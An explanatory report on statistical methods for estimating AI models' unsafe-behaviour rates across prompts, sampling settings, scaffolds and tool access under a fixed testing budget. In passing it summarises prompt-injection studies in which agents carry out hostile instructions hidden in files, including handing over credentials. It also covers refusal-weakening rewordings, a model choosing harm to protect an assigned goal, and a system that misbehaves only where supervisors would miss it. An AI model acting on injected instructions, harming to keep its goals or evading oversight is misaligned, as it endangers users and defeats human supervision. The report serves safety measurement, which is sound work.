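# Estimating how often an AI model behaves dangerously across deployment settings on a limited testing budget

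## What is being estimated, and why can it not be measured everywhere?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use such models to build chat assistants and agents, which are systems that let a model operate software on a person's behalf, for example to search the web, edit files or run code. Before releasing a model, a company's staff and sometimes outside testers check how often it does something dangerous, such as explaining how to make a poison or deleting data without permission. The testers choose some prompts, run the model in a particular way and count the runs in which it behaves dangerously.

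How often a model behaves dangerously depends on how it is run. The same model may refuse a request in a plain chat window but carry it out as an agent with a command line. Wording, surrounding software and technical options combine in more ways than anyone can test well. The problem is to estimate the rate of dangerous behaviour across all those combinations from a limited number of runs.

### Settings and unsafe rates

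A *setting*, written s, is one full specification of how someone runs a model. Two of its four parts are the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the sampling parameters, which control how random the output is. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i, and the software picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the *temperature*. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. In the limit as T approaches zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

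The third part is the *scaffold* (or harness), the software around the model that structures its prompts, splits up tasks and passes on its actions. A simple scaffold only relays messages. A more elaborate one might prompt the model for a plan, give each step to a new copy of the model, and return any error messages so that the copy can try again. The last part, tool access, is the set of actions the model can take through the scaffold, which ranges from none to running any command on a computer.

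Even with all four parts fixed, the outcome varies. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat a model's response as one draw of a random variable, because the model draws each token at random given the tokens before it. To learn the distribution, they fix the prompt and the sampling parameters, run the task many times in separate sessions with no shared memory, and tally the responses. The *unsafe rate* p(s) is the probability that one run at setting s shows the dangerous behaviour under study. At temperature zero, a single chat reply should in principle be the same every time, so p(s) is either 0 or 1.

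A *judge* usually decides which runs count as unsafe. It is a classifier, in most cases another language model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsafe rate of a single prompt as the probability that the judge marks a sampled reply as harmful. On the paper's main benchmark, the judge gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 and above count as harmful. A different threshold would produce a different rate, so the judge and its threshold are part of the definition of the behaviour, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

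For agents, *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) adds to the definition an environment that returns the results of tool calls, and its judge reads the whole sequence of actions. It counts runs with malformed tool calls as safe, since those calls never reach the environment. This convention is reasonable, but an agent can then score as safe because it makes mistakes in its tool calls, and a scaffold that repairs those calls can raise the unsafe rate without any change in the model.

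A single run gives very little information about p(s). Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, using no jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat that training). With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1.0, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For many of these requests, the unsafe rate is small but not zero, and a test with one reply each would have classified them as safe.

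### The average, the failure region and the worst setting

A tester can use p(s) to estimate the average rate across settings, find the settings where the rate is high, or find the single worst setting. People often confuse these goals, which require different tests.

The average unsafe rate is the sum of w(s)p(s) over all settings, where w(s) is the probability of drawing setting s. The probabilities w(s) make up the *reference distribution*. The *failure region* is the set of settings whose unsafe rate exceeds a chosen threshold τ. The worst setting is the one with the largest p(s).

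Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of runs at every setting, while model B always misbehaves in one setting out of a hundred and never in the others. If all settings are weighted equally, both average 1%. At a threshold of 10%, A has no failure region, while B's covers 1% of the settings. The worst rate is 1% for A and 100% for B. A company could make B safe by blocking a few settings, if it knew which, but blocking settings would not lower A's rate.

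To estimate the average, the tester draws settings at random from the reference distribution, runs each once and counts the dangerous runs. To map the failure region, the tester needs repeated runs at individual settings, especially where the label is uncertain because the rate is close to τ. To find the worst setting, the tester searches through the settings and can drop one as soon as it is clearly safer than the worst found so far.

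Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use three measures close to these, with only the prompt varying. Their "worst-query risk" is the highest rate among n prompts. Their "behavior frequency" is the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold, which is the size of the failure region but not its location. "Aggregate risk" is the probability that n prompts, answered once each, produce the behaviour at least once:

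1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When the individual rates are small, this probability is close to 1 − exp(−n × average rate), so it can be estimated from the average rate and the size of the deployment, n.

An average has no meaning without a stated reference distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models run on for 20,000 tokens or more, a fault that wastes computing power. They generated prompts by a random procedure that picks tokens from a language model's vocabulary, so the choice of that language model fixed the reference distribution. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B ran on in 54.5% of cases when the prompts were built from its own vocabulary. Under the same definition of the fault, it ran on in only 0.93% of cases when they were built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from another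 company. Eshra and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, and that the model has no intrinsic failure rate underlying both results. They also warn against using either number to forecast everyday use, since hardly anyone types such prompts.

One remedy is to take the reference distribution from everyday use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers start from real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They use about 1.3 million conversations and can state results as rates per 100,000. Results from prompts that testers pick to provoke failures cannot be read as rates in everyday use. But the main experiments leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic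 from programmers' own applications and from OpenAI's coding agent. The rates therefore apply only to the remaining traffic, which includes little of the agent work in which scaffold and tools matter most.

Equal weights are also a choice, because a tester who gives five temperatures the same weight assumes that users run the model at each of them equally often. The worst setting and the failure region depend only on which settings are on the list, but the share of use that falls inside the failure region also depends on the weights.

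### Why very small rates matter

Angell and colleagues point out that a model that fails once in a million runs and answers a million queries a day would produce, on average, one harmful output daily. (On any given day the chance of at least one is about 63%.) Real volumes are larger. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so the same failure rate would produce an average of 2,500 harmful outputs daily. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the number at 1.2 billion.

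That multiplication is valid only if the rate is an average over all messages. A rate measured on requests for weapons instructions applies only to the few people who make such requests. Whether 2,500 incidents a day is tolerable also depends on what the incidents are. That many rude replies may well be tolerable, but Jones and colleagues are concerned with failures that could be catastrophic even if they happen once. They observe that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that events developers almost never see in testing will happen with some regularity after release.

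Wu and Hilton gave the problem its usual form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs, "even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes this statement in *Probabilistic Methods*, part of its research agenda, and invites researchers to work on the problem, which it calls low-probability estimation.

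AISI gives a reason unrelated to volume. An AI system that intends to subvert human supervision may act harmfully only in the rare cases where it can expect its supervisors to miss it. Such a system would be an extreme version of model B, with an unsafe rate near 1 in a tiny failure region and near zero elsewhere, so a very low average rate would not show that it is safe. The agenda therefore lists a second question, whether one can construct the contexts in which a system would behave maliciously, which in this report's terms is a search for the worst setting.

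### The arithmetic of direct sampling

*Direct sampling*, or plain Monte Carlo, is the method everyone starts from: run the model n times and report the fraction of unsafe runs. Its accuracy follows from a short calculation, which Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, set out for engineers who estimate the chance that a building or bridge fails. Score each run 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A single score has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing by p expresses it as a share of the rate itself:

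relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

For small p this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, that means about 100,000 runs, and even then a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per thousand. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs.

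Often the tester sees no failures at all. The estimated rate is then zero and the formula above doesn't help, but the tester can still calculate how large the true rate could be. If a setting has unsafe rate p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so zero failures in n runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and gives it as valid for n above 30.

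| True unsafe rate | Average runs per failure | Clean runs needed to rule the rate out (95%) | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 30 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

Rates in the lower half of this table occur in practice. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured one misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, at 35.2 per 100,000 conversations. Estimating that rate to a precision of 10% would take about 284,000 conversations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where the same precision would require between ten million and a hundred billion runs.

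Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of direct sampling does not depend on how many dimensions the problem has or on the shape of the failure region. Six thousand runs measure an average over twelve thousand settings just as accurately as an average over twelve. But direct sampling fails for maps, because each entry on the map needs its own n runs.

### Twelve thousand settings and six thousand runs

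Suppose a testing team wants to know how often a new model goes along with harmful requests. The team has 4 scaffolds, 3 levels of tool access (none, read-only, full) and 5 temperatures, which make 60 configurations. It also has 200 prompts, each of which can be run in every configuration, so there are 12,000 settings. The budget is 6,000 runs, enough to test at most half of the settings.

The team can estimate the overall average quite well. If it draws settings at random with equal weights and the average unsafe rate is 1%, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, or 13% of the rate. If none of the 6,000 runs shows unsafe behavior, the average is probably below 1 in 2,000.

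Now suppose it wants a rate for each configuration. If the budget is spread evenly, each configuration gets 100 runs, and even if all 100 are clean, the unsafe rate could still be near 3%. The medical article *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitoring, where the first 100 come to no harm. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients without harm don't show that it is zero.

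A bound of 3% is loose, and comparing 60 configurations makes the problem worse. If every configuration had a true unsafe rate of 1%, about 22 of the 60 would show no failures in their 100 runs. The team might take those 22 for the safe ones, even though the differences on its map would be due to chance alone. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% in each configuration would take 6 million runs, a thousand times the team's budget.

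Single settings are even harder to measure. The team has one run for every two settings, so half go untested and the other half get one try each. Suppose one prompt makes the model misbehave every time in one configuration. If the team tries 100 of the 200 prompts there, chosen at random, it has a 50% chance of missing that prompt. The list of 12,000 settings is also incomplete, because temperature is continuous, engineers keep writing new scaffolds, and any request can be worded in countless other ways. For these reasons, Garcia-Lorite and Merino call exhaustive validation infeasible.

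Agent runs are expensive, which limits how much a larger budget would help. Eshra and colleagues had to cap their tests of two commercial models at 3,700 evaluations per estimate because of the provider's charges, even though each evaluation was a single reply to a short prompt. An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the transcript, and the model rereads the transcript before its next move. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over a run of 50 steps, compared with 2,000 for a single step. Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in price but don't eliminate it. Each run also needs a computer for the agent to work on, which must be restored afterward, and the judge has a much longer record to read. On these illustrative figures, the team's 6,000 runs would take about 15 billion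 tokens, and the 6 million runs needed for an accurate rate in each configuration would take 15 trillion.

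## How much does the unsafe rate change with prompt, sampling, scaffold and tools?

Tests at one setting help estimate the unsafe rate at another only if the two rates are related. A *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute, relies on such relations to predict the rate at untested settings from past tests. If the rate changes gradually along some dimension, such as temperature, a few runs can cover a wide range of values, but if it jumps, each setting needs its own runs. A tester therefore wants to know how much the prompt, sampling, scaffold and tools each change the rate, and whether the change is gradual.

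### Prompts

Even the answer format can change the result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 220 questions to five models twice, once with answer options and once without. The questions came from five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. On the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses, removing the options raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3%. It also raised scores by about 5 points on questions about social bias and 6 points on questions about common misconceptions, but lowered them by 9 points on a general-knowledge test.

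The size of the gap depended on the model. On the sycophancy questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so their ranking reversed. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones.

Rewording a request can matter as much. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) used 50 requests for ways to make chemical compounds more harmful. They sent each request three times and counted it as a failure if at least one reply was harmful. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna each failed on 4% of the original requests. They then tried two rewordings that kept the harmful intent. The first raised GPT-5.5's failure rate to 20% but left GPT-6-Luna's at 4%, and the second raised the rates to 26% and 16%. Both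 rewordings are known ways of weakening refusals, so these results are a poor guide to the effect of an innocent paraphrase.

A longer change to the prompt can have a more regular effect. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B a goal that it could keep only by doing harm. They first stated each conflict in a few lines and then embedded it in a fictional scenario. For both versions they computed the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the probability of the harmful choice divided by the probability of refusal. Across 94 conflicts, the scenario lowered the log-odds by a roughly constant amount. With d as the log-odds in the short version, the fitted line was

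log-odds with scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 d

The conflicts also stayed in roughly the same order of risk (a rank correlation of 0.69).

The same shift in log-odds changes the rate by different amounts depending on where the rate starts. On the fitted line, a conflict with a 99.3% chance of harm in the short version drops to 12% in the scenario, whereas one that starts at 99.995% drops only to 97%. Rates near 0 or 1 were common, occurring in 197 of 252 conflicts in a related test where the model first made its choice and then acted on it. The same edit to a prompt can therefore appear to do nothing in one case and reverse the model's behaviour in another. A surrogate model is more likely to be accurate if it predicts log-odds and then converts them to rates.

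The subject of a request also affects whether its unsafe rate is near 0% or 100%. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times on each model. A judge labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. In an exploratory breakdown by subject, 89% of the requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen attributes the difference to safety training, which gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

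### Temperature and other sampling options

The unsafe rate of a chat prompt varies continuously with the temperature T, though it can rise steeply, or rise and then fall. The rate is the total probability of all the replies that the judge would mark unsafe. Each reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which vary continuously with T, so the total does too.

Two other common sampling parameters, top-k and top-p, don't have this guarantee. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling allows only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A token just outside the cut-off can't be picked, but a tiny change in p can make it available.

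The top-p and top-k cut-offs seem to matter less than temperature. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied all three settings on two small reasoning models (7 and 8 billion parameters), which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model replied five times to each harmful request. For one model, the share of requests for which all five replies were safe fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect on safety. Results from two small models are weak evidence that top-p and top-k can be ignored elsewhere.

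Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, gave seven open models 2,650 prompts and resampled those that each model refused under greedy decoding. They used temperatures up to 2.0, with cut-offs on unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. In a single sample at temperature 2.0, the models refused 84% to 98% of these prompts again, depending on the model and benchmark. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Such a reply need not be harmful, and about half of the 2,650 prompts were themselves harmless.

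In Larsen's tests, the models became less consistent as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed among five replies rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. Yet across the models, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suspects that sampling at high temperature made some replies too incoherent to help anyone. The 3.0% also excludes partial answers, which were labelled separately.

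These studies agree that a higher temperature makes replies more variable, but not that it makes harmful replies more frequent on average. When the same number of harmful replies is spread over more prompts, more prompts yield at least one, so the conclusion can depend on whether a study counts harmful replies or the prompts that produce them. For example, Angell and colleagues found a jump between one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled ones, but that comparison changes both the temperature and the number of attempts.

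Even at temperature zero, which should in theory make outputs repeatable, between 5% and 12% of the requests changed label, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to small differences in arithmetic on graphics processors and to inconsistency in the judge. A tester who assumes that every request's unsafe rate at temperature zero is exactly 0 or 1 will therefore sometimes be wrong.

Many models let the user switch reasoning on or off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both modes in three small DeepSeek models and found poor safety only with reasoning on. Jiang and colleagues tested four reasoning lengths in models from the same family. The models were least safe at the default length, and safer when they skipped reasoning, reasoned only briefly, or were forced by the software to reason for much longer than usual. A surrogate model fitted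 as a straight line between the shortest and longest settings would therefore miss the peak in the unsafe rate at the default length.

### Scaffolds

Gringras's main experiment compares scaffolds on identical questions. It covers six models in their versions of February 2026 and 2,617 test items from four benchmarks. Gringras registered the analysis plan in advance, though with some later changes, and scored 60,112 runs after removing faulty records. Each model answered the items in four ways:

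- In the direct condition, the model got the question in a single call.
- In ReAct, a common agent design, the model could alternate between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the task into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the results.

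The benchmarks measure social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras calls these proxies and did not test catastrophic behaviour, such as help with weapons or deliberate deception of supervisors. An "unsafe" result on these benchmarks is often a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The safe rate fell by 7.3 points under map-reduce (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of direct prompting, the margin Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. Results for individual models vary much more. In the table, all columns after the first show changes from direct prompting in percentage points.

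| Model | Safe answers, direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

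On the same 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. The average change over the five models with data was 0.4 points, far smaller than the change in either of these two.

Part of the damage from map-reduce is a change in the measurement. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a model split up a question, it nearly always left out the answer options. In the inputs Gringras recorded, markers of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the 150 first sub-questions, 3 of the 148 second ones and 5 of the 125 third ones. The calls that answered the sub-questions were therefore usually answering open questions. The final call saw the options again and had to match those answers to one of the options.

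To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras added them back to every sub-question and reran 200 bias and truthfulness items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Anyone who uses this scaffold will still get the worse answers, but for most of the models, a large part of the drop came from the missing options rather than from weakened safety training.

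A nearly unchanged average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The critic scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions whose passage leaves the answer open, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on those whose passage contains the answer.

The critic's instructions were to look for bias, and a follow-up experiment suggests that such wording has a large effect. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions for the reviewing calls. With neutral instructions, accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than 4 points in every model. With aggressive instructions to hunt for bias, it fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. A label such as "critic scaffold" is therefore too coarse for a map, because scaffolds with the same structure can behave quite differently if their instructions differ.

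### Why agent studies report larger effects

Studies of working agents, which usually call the scaffold a harness, have found much bigger differences. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, built 128 simulated workflows. In each one the user asks for something harmless, while a file, message or other untrusted item that the agent encounters contains a hostile instruction. A run counts as a successful attack if the agent carries out the hostile aim. The researchers ran every case three times, which makes 384 runs for each pair of model and harness. Across 14 pairs, the attacks succeeded in between 12.6% and 80.9% of runs. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses:

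| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds.

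Lee and colleagues tested the same models alone and inside five harnesses for scientific work. On plainly worded chemistry requests, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% alone, 2% inside a harness called STELLA, and 72% inside another called DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna failed on 4% with or without DrugAgent. They also used an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the model's earlier replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model was in a harness. Because the attack adapts to its target, the prompts changed along with the harness.

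Both sets of findings can be right. ReAct and the critic were nearly equivalent on average in Gringras's data, but individual combinations of model and benchmark moved much further. With the critic, GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on the bias questions, while DeepSeek gained 9.7 on truthfulness. Both scaffolds were also light, keeping the full question in view and giving the model nothing consequential to do. ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt, and about a quarter of the runs used any of them. An agent harness, by contrast, adds its own instructions, files, memory and permissions.

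The kinds of failure also differ between setups. An instruction hidden in a file can mislead only a system that reads files, so a bare model answering quiz questions cannot fail that way. Bai and colleagues describe a case where GLM-5.2 handed over credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. They suggest that harnesses differ in how they present an instruction's source and authority, but add that single cases cannot establish the cause.

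### Tool access

Some unsafe behaviours are possible only with certain tools. An agent with no tool that can delete files has a deletion rate of zero, and adding such a tool can make the rate jump. It is harder to find out whether tools make a model more willing to do harm, because removing a tool usually also changes the instructions and the required answer format.

Lee and colleagues switched off the tools in two of their harnesses and repeated the automated attack on two models. In STELLA, the success rate went from 54% to 52% with GPT-5.5 and from 30% to 28% with GPT-6-Luna. In Biomni, it went from 56% to 60% with GPT-5.5 and from 28% to 22% with GPT-6-Luna. Both models were at 2% without a harness, so most of the increase remained without the tools. This suggests that other parts of the harness caused it, such as the instructions or the repeated calls to the model. But with 50 requests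 per condition, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to 10 points if the samples are independent, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect of the tools. STELLA also kept its code interpreter, which it needs to produce an answer.

Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen2.5-32B the same 94 fictional scenarios and asked it either to describe its next action in a sentence or to issue the action as a tool call. The harmful rate was 47.8% in free text and 73.8% with tool calls. The model made a clear choice between harm and refusal about equally often in both conditions (92% and 87% of responses), so the increase came from choosing harm over refusal more often. The comparison shows the effect of having to answer with a tool call from a list of five tools, rather than the effect of giving the model more power over the world.

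They then moved the conflicts into a simulated mailbox, where the model could act over several turns. The tools were the same throughout, and only the amount of information given at the start varied:

- When the relevant messages were open and the prompt stated which harmful action would save the goal, the harmful rate was 45.3%.
- When the messages were open but the model had to work out the action for itself, the rate was 25.4%.
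- When the model also had to find the messages with its tools, the rate was 2.8%.

The last figure is low partly because the model never got as far as choosing between harm and refusal in 84% of runs. About one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. With a more capable model, or a scaffold that makes the mailbox easier to navigate, the agent might reach that choice far more often, and the unsafe rate could then rise even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

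Neither experiment isolates tool access. A cleaner test would hold the scaffold, its instructions and the response format fixed and vary only what the tools can do. Until testers have such results for their model, it is safest to assume that each level of tool access has its own unsafe rate.

### What this means for a map

In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The 0.5% is not enough reason to leave scaffolds out of a map, because it reflects a scaffold's effect averaged over models and benchmarks, and the loss for Opus and the gain for Llama 4 cancel out in that average. The effect of a scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

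The figures from Bai and colleagues show that a simple surrogate model can predict poorly when models and harnesses interact strongly. Suppose a tester has results for eleven of the twelve pairs in the table above and wants to predict the last. The simplest approach assumes that each model has a typical attack success rate and that each harness adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Hermes, this predicts a rate of 37%, but the measured rate is 65%. Working in log-odds does not help here, as the prediction is then 35%. When each pair is predicted this way from the other eleven, the average error is 14 points, several times larger than the variation between repeated runs.

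The team with 12,000 settings and 6,000 runs has good reason to use runs at one temperature to estimate the unsafe rate at neighbouring temperatures, but much less reason to do the same across its 4 scaffolds and 3 levels of tool access. The behaviour of earlier models in the same scaffolds is also a weak guide to the new model's behaviour. If the team treats the 12 combinations of scaffold and tool access as separate problems, each gets 500 runs, spread over 200 prompts and five temperatures. Even if a combination had no failures in its 500 runs, the team could rule out only average rates above about 0.6% for that combination.

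## Can a statistical model predict the rate at untested settings?

If the team with 6,000 runs separately estimates the rate in each of its 60 settings (combinations of scaffold, tool access and temperature), it has only 100 runs per estimate. A surrogate model can improve each estimate by also using runs from the other settings. Logistic regression and Gaussian processes both suit this problem. Logistic regression describes each setting by a few factors and estimates the effect of each factor. A Gaussian process predicts similar rates for similar settings.

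### Logistic regression

Logistic regression works with odds. The odds of an unsafe run are p/(1 − p), so a rate of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. For the team's configurations, the simplest version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + scaffold effect + tool effect + temperature effect

Here b is the log-odds in a baseline configuration, such as the simplest scaffold with no tools at temperature zero. Each of the other 3 scaffolds, 2 levels of tool access and 4 temperatures has its own coefficient. That makes 10 coefficients including b, whereas estimating each configuration separately would require 60 rates. Software finds the coefficients that make the recorded results most probable. If x is the predicted log-odds, the predicted rate is 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

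Adding a coefficient to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, called the odds ratio. Suppose the baseline rate is 1%, one scaffold has an odds ratio of 3, and full tool access has an odds ratio of 4. Either change alone leaves the rate below 4%. Both together multiply the odds by 12, from 0.0101 to 0.121, which is a rate of about 10.8%. The team can make this prediction without testing that scaffold with full tool access.

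The prediction is wrong if the two changes interact. If the scaffold makes the tools easier to misuse, the odds might be another five times higher, and the rate would be 38%. If the scaffold blocks the dangerous tools, the rate might stay near 3%. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), one change of prompt wording raised GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden tool calls by 21 to 29 percentage points in pharmaceutical, financial and software-operations tasks, but lowered it by 19 points in human-resources tasks. A regression with a single coefficient for the wording would predict a shift in the same direction everywhere.

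The team can add interaction terms, but the more it adds, the less testing the regression saves. In the example, including all the pairwise interactions adds 26 coefficients. Including the three-way interactions as well brings the total to 60, one for each configuration, so fitting the regression is then equivalent to estimating every configuration separately.

Leaving interactions out makes the team's comparisons more precise, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the true rate is 1% everywhere and the team compares two scaffolds, each with 1,500 runs and about 15 failures. The 95% interval for the odds ratio then runs from about 0.5 to 2. For two of the 12 combinations of scaffold and tool access, each with about 5 failures, the interval widens to between 0.3 and 3.5. For two single configurations with one failure each, it extends to a factor of 16 in either direction. These figures treat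 all runs as independent, but runs on the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes. Gringras, who also used logistic regression to compare scaffolds, therefore grouped the runs by test item when calculating standard errors.

Effects are better measured as odds ratios than as differences in rates. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues point out in *Propensity Inference* (2026) that rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, although the first is a much bigger relative change. Changes from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds. Odds ratios also keep predicted rates between 0% and 100%, whereas adding percentage points can push them outside that range.

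### Sharing information between prompts

The formula above leaves out the prompts and so treats them all as equally risky, although the prompt often matters more than anything else. Giving each of the 200 prompts its own coefficient would add 199 coefficients to estimate, with only 30 runs per prompt. A hierarchical model is a compromise between these two options. It gives each prompt its own effect but assumes that the effects come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, whose mean and spread the software estimates from all the prompts together. This moves each prompt's estimate towards the average, and moves it further if the prompt has few runs, which statisticians call partial pooling.

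A simpler, related model shows the arithmetic. Suppose its assumed distribution of failure rates across prompts has the same weight as 100 earlier runs of each prompt with 1 failure. A prompt with no failures in 30 runs then gets an estimate of 1/130, or 0.8%, instead of zero. A prompt with 3 failures in 30 gets 4/130, or 3.1%, instead of 10%. Both estimates are sensible if the prompts are broadly alike. But a prompt that failed in all 30 runs would get an estimate of only 24%, which is far too low. The assumed distribution treats a prompt that always fails as almost impossible, although rates near 0 and 1 were common in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments. A team worried about a few very dangerous prompts needs a distribution that allows for them.

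*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) handles this choice by repeating the calculation over a range of starting assumptions and reporting the lowest and highest results. It applies this method to an overall failure probability, which is a weighted sum of the rates in different domains. When there is little data, the two results are far apart, so the reader can see how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

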